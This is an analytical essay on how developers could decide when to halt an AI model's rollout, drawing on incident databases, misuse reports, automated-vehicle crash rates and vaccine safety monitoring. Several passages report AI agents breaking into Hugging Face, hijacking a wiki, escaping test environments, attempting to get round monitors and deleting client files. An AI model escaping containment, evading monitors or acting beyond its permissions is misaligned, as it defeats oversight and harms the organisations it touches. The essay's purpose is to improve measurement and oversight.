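The J&J pause did relatively little harm because Americans could get two other vaccines, and J&J's had accounted for fewer than 5% of the doses given so far. Critics argued that the pause frightened people away from vaccination in general. Vaccinations did fall after mid-April, but by then many of the people most eager for a vaccine had already had one, so it is hard to tell how much the pause contributed.

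A late halt does more harm when there are more users. If the new version of the assistant doubles the rate of serious events, each week of delay adds about 100 events at the 1% stage and about 10,000 at full release. A false halt is also worse at full release because more customers depend on the new version, and it does harm if the new version is safer than the old one in other ways. But the developer can correct a false halt by resuming the rollout, whereas it can't undo injuries that happened because a halt came late.

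A developer can turn this comparison into a threshold. It should halt when the probability that the new version is harmful exceeds:

cost of a false halt ÷ (cost of a false halt + cost of a late halt)

If a late halt would do ten times as much damage as a false one, the developer should halt the rollout once it thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance of harm, or about 9%. It shouldn't use a p-value for this, because the chance of harm also depends on how often new versions turn out to be harmful. A p-value of 0.09 therefore doesn't mean a 9% or a 91% chance that the new version is harmful.

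Suppose 10 of a developer's next 100 releases will double the rate of serious harm. A test that detects 92% of these and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe releases will catch about nine harmful releases and halt four or five safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If the comparison is as biased as Schuemie and colleagues' uncorrected one, which gave false alarms 28% of the time, the developer will halt about 25 safe releases to catch the same nine. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

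## Incident counts and the problem of the missing denominator

To use any of these thresholds, a developer has to know how many harmful events have happened and how much the model was used over the same period. Many events are never counted, and companies rarely publish usage figures. Without usage as the denominator, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rise in incidents means the model has become more dangerous or is just being used more.

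### How an event becomes a count

Suppose an accounting firm uses the assistant as an agent, which carries out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions. While tidying a shared drive, the agent deletes a folder of client records. Before the deletion is counted, someone has to notice it, decide that it is real, check whether it is already on file, link it to a model version, grade its severity and record it. It can go uncounted if any of these steps fails.

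Developers rely heavily on software to detect events. Sidhu and colleagues describe classifiers that screen conversations live, slower ones that re-examine what the first set flags, and others that periodically scan stored logs. A classifier trained to detect dangerous text may not flag a command to delete a folder.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured how often people, rather than automated monitors, noticed a failure. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers, engineers and other people reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Many of the monitors had been adapted from tools built for other kinds of software, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

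Most of these incidents were technical failures such as outages and failed deployments, and few would count as harm to a person. Among the severe incidents the researchers studied closely, 14.5% involved bad output, such as gibberish or a broken content filter, and they note that users often reported such failures. Software can detect an outage far more easily than bad medical advice, so monitors probably miss a larger share of the harms that matter for a halt than of outages.

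The 38.3% also covers only incidents that somebody recorded. A developer can estimate how many went unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose monitors found 60 cases, users reported 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The monitors found half the cases users reported. If they also found half of all cases, there were about 120 in total, and the two lists together contain only 80. The real number is probably higher, because monitors and users both tend to notice the most blatant cases.

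Next, someone has to decide whether a report is real. In Microsoft's AI services, 11.0% of incidents raised by monitors and 6.6% of those reported by people were false alarms. One monitor opened an incident whenever more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Staff can also overlook a real problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

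Incident counts often omit near misses too. If the accounting firm had denied the agent permission to delete files, the failed attempt would have revealed the same fault, but staff would have had no damage to report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries record them routinely.

Then someone has to decide whether several reports describe one event. The AI Incident Database files the Hugging Face intrusion as a single incident with 12 reports. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from the news, has at least three entries that arose from it: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* on 21 July, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* a week later, and *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* in August, which is mainly about the company's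 response. Grouping can also shrink a count, as with the Grok images. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 as one incident.

Linking an event to a model is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because the fault may lie in the model, in the customer's instructions or in a tool the agent used. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools to tell these apart. The accounting firm has none of this and doesn't know which version it was using. Outside observers may not know either. The AI Incident Database's entry on Hugging Face lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" among the systems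 involved.

Severity grading can also hide an event. An engineer who sees one deleted folder and no injury may grade it as minor. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents stayed open longest. If a hundred firms each had a folder deleted, each firm's report would then stay open in its own low-priority file.

Finally, the company has to decide whether to disclose an incident. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

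These losses compound. If each of the six steps kept 70% of events, about 118 of every 1,000 would reach a public record. If the developer then improved every step to 80%, the record would show about 262, more than double the count for the same amount of harm.

### What public databases can show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual review of the field. Until 2022, the yearly total had stayed below 100. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average rate, it would record almost eleven times as many incidents in a year as the AI Incident Database did in 2025.

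The gap comes mainly from how the two collect their entries. Human editors at the AI Incident Database check each submission, which produces better records but adds them slowly and favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD uses software to search news in many languages and to write the explanation of why each event counts. In the Hugging Face entry, the software classified the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which a human editor might well dispute.

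Neither database records how much people used the systems involved. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025. If AI use doubled that year, the rate per use fell by about 22%, but if use grew by a quarter, the rate rose by about 24%. Microsoft's internal figures have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that AI incidents had increased nearly tenfold by GPT-4's release in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period, and attributed the rise to the model's popularity. The paper omits the actual numbers because of company policy, so readers can't check this explanation.

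Press attention also affects the totals. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, described the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. A reporter is more likely to write about a chatbot's bad advice in a month when chatbots are already in the news. The database also encourages submissions with a leaderboard, and its editors keep adding incidents to past years, so last year's total can still grow.

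A survey avoids part of this problem because it has a denominator. In the survey of organisations that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures suggest that incidents became more frequent where they already occurred but did not spread to more organisations, which the databases could not have shown. The survey still depends on managers knowing about their organisations' incidents, and it doesn't adjust for how much each organisation used AI.

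The databases are more useful as collections of cases. A developer that reads a single well-documented report of an agent deleting a company's files can add that event to its own stopping criterion before the same thing happens to its customers.

### Tens of thousands of flags

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources listed escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get round monitors.

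The total includes both failed and successful attempts, and both real use and internal tests, in some of which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but the reviews were unfinished, so some may have caused harm that had not yet been found. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in early October, when it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

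In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and cited at least 80 cyber incidents, according to TNOnline's *Estado da Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança*. Inc. Russia reported that, according to the lawsuit, most of them had not been public before. OpenAI denied that it had systematically neglected safety. Anthropic had published a smaller count, three break-ins, in July. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company found them by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

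| Figure | What it counts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Problematic steps by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in tests and real use | Hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, plus an unknown amount of real use |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI alerted | Not published |
| At least 80 | Cyber incidents at OpenAI, as the state counts them | Not published |
| 3 | Incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked an outside organisation | More than 141,000 evaluation runs |

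These four figures cover different companies and periods, so they can't be steps in one pipeline. But each could be called "the number of incidents", and only one would trigger a rule that required a halt at 1,000 incidents.

Only Anthropic's figure gives a usable rate, about 21 per million runs. It is based on just three events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 62 per million. The figure also covers tests, not customers' work. In Anthropic's reported tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model couldn't complete them any other way. A company can raise its count of flags by running more tests like these, so a trigger based on the raw total would penalise the companies that test most.

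### Why automated vehicles can have a rate

Automated vehicles come closer to having a hard endpoint than any other widely deployed AI system. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, an insurance claim or a hospital record, and the car logs its mileage.

Since June 2021, a standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, was operating at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report regardless of who was at fault, much as trial staff record adverse events before judging their cause.

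Even this system has no denominator. NHTSA warns that companies don't have to submit their mileage, that several companies may report the same crash, and that a crash is more likely to be reported if the car can send data to its manufacturer. Outsiders therefore depend on companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, does so.

Waymo compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles, and Waymo reported about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 90% figure is based on few crashes. At the human rate Waymo used, a little over 0.2 per million miles, people would have had nearly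 30 such crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about three.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, so even here the usable endpoint is injury. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that, by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower.

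The main arguments are about the human comparator:

- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Waymo's researchers raise the human rate by nearly half to allow for this. Without the adjustment, 2.8 would become about 1.9, still about three times Waymo's rate.
- **Roads.** City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so a fair comparison needs the same kinds of road in the same cities. Tesla has compared one crash per 6 million miles or more with its Autopilot system against a US average of one per 700,000. But people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, and Tesla and the national statistics define a crash differently.
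- **Drivers and cars.** The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

Waymo employees did much of this work, but the company doesn't control police and insurance records, and other researchers can rerun the comparison. Companies can still mislead regulators about a particular crash, as Cruise did in 2023 by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

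Airbag deployments are an especially good endpoint because the car's sensors trigger them, in human-driven and driverless cars alike. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent. For an agent that buys things, a payment that a bank reverses might come close, because the bank decides on and records each reversal.

### What a rate for a chatbot or agent would need

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to crashes per million miles is events per million conversations, counted separately at each level of severity. Suppose each user has ten conversations in the first week of the assistant's rollout, and reviewers grade the events without knowing which version produced them.

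| Severity | Old version, 990 million conversations | Rate per million | New version, 10 million conversations | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a few hours of lost work | 99,000 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| Serious, such as a hospital stay | 990 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Fatal | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 101 | 920 | 92 |

The overall rate is lower for the new version, but serious events have doubled, with 20 observed where the old rate predicts 10. The same figures raised an alarm under several of the monitoring plans in the previous section. The developer can learn almost nothing from the absence of deaths, because the old rate predicts only 0.1 deaths.

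The developer also needs to know how many events its reviewers never received, which it could estimate by having them read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 10,000 and find three minor events, the new version had about 300 unrecorded minor events per million conversations, more than three times the recorded rate. With only three cases, though, the real figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 880. Sampling doesn't work for serious events, because at 2 per million, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 conversations to find one, and the transcript might not mention the hospital anyway. Sampling also means reading private conversations that gave no cause for concern.

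If the developer misses the same share of events in both versions, the comparison between them is still valid. The developer can check whether the shares match by reading equal-sized random samples from each version.

An agent's work is harder to divide into units. One task may take ten minutes and another ten hours, so events per million tasks would make an agent look worse as customers trusted it with longer jobs. Hours of work would be a closer equivalent to miles driven. But an agent that can only read files has less opportunity to do damage than one that can delete them, just as a car is less likely to hit a pedestrian on a motorway than on a city street. A developer would therefore need separate rates for each level of permission, and would have fewer events in each. It would also need a rule for counting events that involve many agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

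### Incident counts as an endpoint

Against the checklist drawn from CAST, the quality of an incident count depends mostly on who does the counting.

| Property | Public databases | A developer's own counts | Injury crashes in automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | No, editors or software decide | Only with a written definition and blinded reviewers | Mostly |
| Complete | No, mainly what the press covers | No, but the developer can estimate some of the gap | Nearly, though not for human drivers |
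| Hard to hide | Yes, once someone publishes | No, unless an outside victim notices | Yes, police and insurers keep records |
| Comparable | No | Yes, while both versions are running | Partly, and people dispute the match |
| Meaningful | Varies by entry | Yes, for serious events | Yes |
| Frequent | Rarely, for a single model | Minor events at any stage, serious ones only later | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths |
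| Prompt | Days to months | Hours to weeks | Days |
| Broad | Yes | Partly, because users can report anything | No, crashes only |

A developer shouldn't halt a rollout because a public incident total has risen, and a regulator shouldn't use public totals to compare companies. A developer's own counts can support a halt during a staged rollout, when it knows the exposure for both versions and can grade events without regard to which version caused them. These counts are weakest when the developer has a reason not to look for incidents, because it controls almost every step from the event to its inclusion in the count.

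A developer can keep a comparison group at full release by leaving a few people on the old version. If it held back 1% of users, the old version would have about 10 serious events a week. At the new version's rate of 2 per million conversations, the same group would have about 20. Chance would then produce a week with 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the developer could detect a doubling within days of full release. The drawback is that 1 million people would go without any improvements in the new version.

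## Misuse reports: banned accounts, abuse tips and threat disclosures

Incident counts depend partly on customers who notice damage and complain. A fraudster who uses the assistant to write fake invoices won't complain, and his victims may never learn that a chatbot wrote them. A developer mostly finds misuse by looking for it, so the number of cases it finds depends on how hard it looks as well as on how much misuse there is.

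### How a developer finds misuse

Developers usually begin the search for misuse with software. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a database of known illegal images, so it finds only copies. Classifiers judge new text and images, so they can catch material nobody has seen before, but they make more mistakes. Reviewers read some of the conversations that the software flags, and the developer may then warn, suspend or ban the user. Cases also come from user reports, which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes as the second half of the company's system, and may come from police or security researchers.

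Flags, bans and successful appeals each count something different. A flag is only an automated guess. A ban removes one account, but one person can open ten accounts, and one account can produce a thousand scam letters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. Successful appeals reveal some mistaken bans, but only among users who appealed.

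Requests from governments reveal even less. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received no government requests for users' conversations or account records, not even in an emergency, although it banned 690,000 accounts in those six months. (Anthropic reports US national security orders separately, a year late and only as a range.)

### Why most flags are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the new version's users hold 10 million conversations a week at the 1% stage of the rollout, 100 of them involve misuse, and the classifier catches 90. It also flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a nurse's question about overdoses, so there are about 111 false flags for each true one.

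If each flag takes two minutes to review, the developer needs eight or nine full-time reviewers at this stage and about 840 at full release. A second, slower classifier can reduce this work by re-checking the flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers get 81 real cases and 100 false ones each week. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the developer trained them on similar examples.

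Raw flags would make a poor trigger for halting a rollout. If the new version doubled misuse, weekly flags would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180, which could easily happen by chance. If the new version instead wrote slightly more vivid fiction, and the false-flag rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, there would be 1,000 extra flags and no extra misuse. But the number of cases that reviewers confirm would rise from 90 to 180 if misuse doubled, which chance could hardly explain.

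### What ban counts can show

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
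| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Misuse of Claude may have doubled during 2025, but the company also changed how it describes its bans. The August page mentions only violations of the Usage Policy. The January page adds breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported regions, so the later count can include someone who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country. Neither page gives the number of users, so outsiders can't calculate a ban rate.

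Anthropic also reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US child-protection clearinghouse in the second half of 2025, about eight times the 613 in the first half. Between the two reports, it added classifiers to its hash-matching so it could find new material as well as known copies. Some of the rise may reflect an increase in such material, but the change in detection could account for all of it.

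### What threat reports can show

Developers also publish threat reports on selected groups they have banned. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on accounts it had traced to Russia and Iran. It did not disclose how many there were, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. It rated the campaigns on a scale that researchers developed for the impact of influence operations. The Russian campaign got a five, the second-highest level and the first five OpenAI had given.

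KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that rating. The Russian operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish outlet covered one of the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. But the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The Iranian operators relied on it more heavily, to polish and pitch articles by seven invented journalists, and OpenAI rated that effort only a four, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*.

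An impact rating separates serious campaigns from trivial ones better than a ban count does, but it doesn't measure how much the model contributed. A trigger based on a rating of five would have halted ChatGPT over a campaign that could probably have managed without it.

A threat report's statistics also depend on which cases the company chose. Goargula AI News (2026) summarised an Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or investigators may have become better at picking the dangerous ones out of more than two million banned accounts.

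### The 1.1 million tips from one company

US companies that find suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), where Anthropic sent its reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 does not necessarily mean that misuse of AI grew by the same factor.

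Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, in NCMEC's category for suspected abuse material in AI training datasets. Amazon had scanned its training data, most of it from outside sources such as the public web, for copies of known images. According to NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material*, Amazon admitted that it over-reports to avoid missing anything, which can produce many false positives. In a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material. The reports concerned data that Amazon had collected, so they don't show how people used its models.

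Amazon's reports didn't help the police much because they contained nothing anyone could act on. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called their volume "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, the remaining reports included more than 12,000 about material in training data. NCMEC also lists more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate abuse material and more than 7,000 of users generating or possessing it. The last group describes serious crimes but makes up less than 0.5% of the 1.5 million reports.

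The reporting form contributed to the confusion. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that a single checkbox covered known images in training data, new AI-generated images and text prompts requesting such images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* found that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. The New York Times corrected a story about the 485,000 reports from that period, but Techdirt thought the correction was also misleading.

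If a regulator had required a halt whenever a company's AI-related tips rose tenfold, Amazon could have had to halt its models because it had checked its training data.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the Grok case, unlike Amazon's, users were plainly misusing the model and outsiders could count the results. Grok has an account on X, the social network that its developer, xAI, owns. Users could tag the account under a photograph and ask it to alter the picture, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real people. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

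Three estimates of the scale used different methods:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Method | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysed the images that the Grok account posted and identified those that were sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and counted only women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
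| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Classified a random sample of 20,000 images with AI assistance, and counted men, women and children | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published Oh's figure. Gomez and colleagues credited it to AI Forensics, a different research group, and described all the images as non-consensual. Most of them probably were, but an image alone can't show whether the person in it agreed.

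The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, has the highest estimate partly because its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, 101 of them apparently of children, and scaled these counts up to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That gives about 23,000 images of children. Sampling error alone puts the range at about 19,000 to 28,000, and software that guesses ages from pictures will also make mistakes. The estimates are crude, but even the lowest would justify a halt.

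Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a 14-fold increase. The share that were sexualised may have changed much less. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The other two studies found shares of 41% and 65% for the following week, although their definitions differ. A trigger based on sexualised images per 1,000 images might therefore have missed the surge, while one based on their daily total would have caught it.

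X was slow to restrict the feature and did so under pressure. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. Authorities in India, Malaysia and the US were also investigating. On 8 January X limited the account's image tools to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block the site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Several governments threatened to suspend X or Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X then stopped the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates this change to 14 January.

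A week after the restriction, the account mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private, where nobody outside the company could count them. Ofcom had no power to investigate those images because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots, but it says xAI restricted the separate service after talking with the regulator.

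Regulators' threats worked much faster than their investigations. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Ofcom was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, and that the European Commission's investigation was still open in December. X had little in place that could have prompted an earlier halt. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". At Oh's rate, each day of delay added about 160,000 images.

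### Which misuse measures could trigger a halt

For the gravest kinds of misuse, one confirmed case should be enough to halt a rollout. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions for a trigger that applies before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the misuse and its result. A confirmed case of a model giving a user real help towards a biological weapon meets all three. Before choosing a rollback, the developer should try the same request on the old version to check whether it gives the same help.

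A single case of fraud can't be the trigger, because some fraud will happen every week. Gomez and colleagues point to banks, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could do the same with confirmed fraud cases per user on each version. It would have to apply the same policy and classifier to both versions throughout the rollout. If it needed to improve the classifier partway through, it could also keep the old one running and use that for the count.

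Test attacks avoid the base-rate problem because the tester already knows that every request is an attempt at misuse. Suppose the developer sends 1,000 known attacks to both versions, and 50 succeed against the old one and 100 against the new. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, and the developer can find it before releasing the new version. Outsiders can run such tests too. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images even after testers said the subjects hadn't consented. But a fixed list contains only known attacks, and a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those. The tests also can't show how many people are attempting such attacks.

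The best measure of the model's own contribution is uplift, the extra success people have with the model compared with other available tools. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some with only a search engine. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 389 volunteers in each group, by the formula for comparing death rates in a trial. A study of that size is too slow for a weekly check, so it makes more sense to measure uplift before the rollout and use the result to decide how strict the other triggers should be.

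### Whether misuse moves to another model

A halt may do little good if the people misusing a model switch to a competitor's, which some can do easily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that threat actors use AI alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models at different points in an operation. A ban might delay a professional group like that by only a few days.

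The Grok case suggests that casual misuse is less likely to move to other tools. According to TechSpot, the other leading sites for such images together made about 79 an hour, so they would have had to make 85 times as many to match Grok's output. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but Grok was easy to use and built into a large social network. Some users may have moved to Grok's own app, where nobody could count their images, which would be a reason to restrict the app as well.

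Displacement raises the chance of harm needed to justify a halt, but a halt can still be justified. In the earlier example, a late halt did ten times as much damage as a false one, so the developer should halt once it estimated a 9% chance of harm. If half the misuse would continue elsewhere, a late halt does five times as much damage, and the threshold rises to 17%. If 90% would continue, late and false halts do equal damage, and the threshold is 50%. A developer that has already measured uplift shouldn't make this adjustment, because uplift already subtracts what people could do with other tools.

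Regulators can limit displacement by restricting every provider at once. An EU ban on tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent took effect in December 2026, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The same article reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users. The ban will be much harder to enforce against people who run open models on their own computers.

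## User complaints and measured distress

Victims of misuse may never learn that a model was involved, but a user who gets bad advice may notice and complain. Drug regulators have collected similar complaints since the 1960s and use them mainly to decide what to investigate.

### How drug regulators use complaints

Once a drug is on sale, anyone who suspects it has harmed a patient can report it without proving the connection. Regulators call this spontaneous reporting. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run together, takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals.

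Most drug reactions are never reported to these systems. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared reports with the true number of reactions, and the typical study found that 94% had gone unreported. Doctors are more likely to report a reaction if it is severe, or if the drug is new or has been in the news. Regulators often don't know how many people took the drug, so they can't calculate the reaction rate.

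They get round this with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about others. Suppose the assistant's new version has 1 million users and the old one has 99 million, and the developer sorts a week's complaints into two types:

| | Dangerous medical advice | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
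| Old version | 990 (c) | 98,010 (d) | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Medical advice accounts for 3% of complaints about the new version and 1% of those about the old one, so the ratio is 3. By a rule of thumb that British researchers published in 2001, a ratio of at least 2 deserves investigation if there are three or more reports and a standard test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

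The ratio can mislead because it also depends on complaints unrelated to medicine. If the new version's tone also irritated people, and other complaints rose from 970 to 2,970, medical advice would fall from 3% to 1% of the total. The signal would disappear even though there were still 30 complaints about medical advice.

The developer can avoid this by comparing complaints per user, because it knows how many users each version has. It received 30 medical complaints per million users of the new version and 10 per million users of the old one. But if the new version came with a more prominent complaint button that doubled complaints of every kind, its rate of medical complaints would double, while the PRR would stay at 3. A developer should therefore calculate both. A regulator that receives complaints about a dozen chatbots, and doesn't know how many people use each, can calculate only the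 PRR.

### Fifteen reports and the RotaShield vaccine

The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998 to protect babies against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 on placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the CDC's advisers recommended watching for more cases.

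According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants by 7 July 1999. Twelve of the 15 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. About 50 of every 100,000 infants develop intussusception each year without the vaccine, so around 15 cases would be normal in the week after 1.5 million doses, and the reports alone showed no excess.

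On 16 July the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine anyway, as *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* recounts. Officials could assume that VAERS had missed many cases, and 13 of the 15 reported cases had followed the first of the three doses, which chance wouldn't explain well. Waiting would also do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. The agency could postpone vaccination until November and collect more data. When an unnecessary halt does this little harm, weak evidence is enough to justify it.

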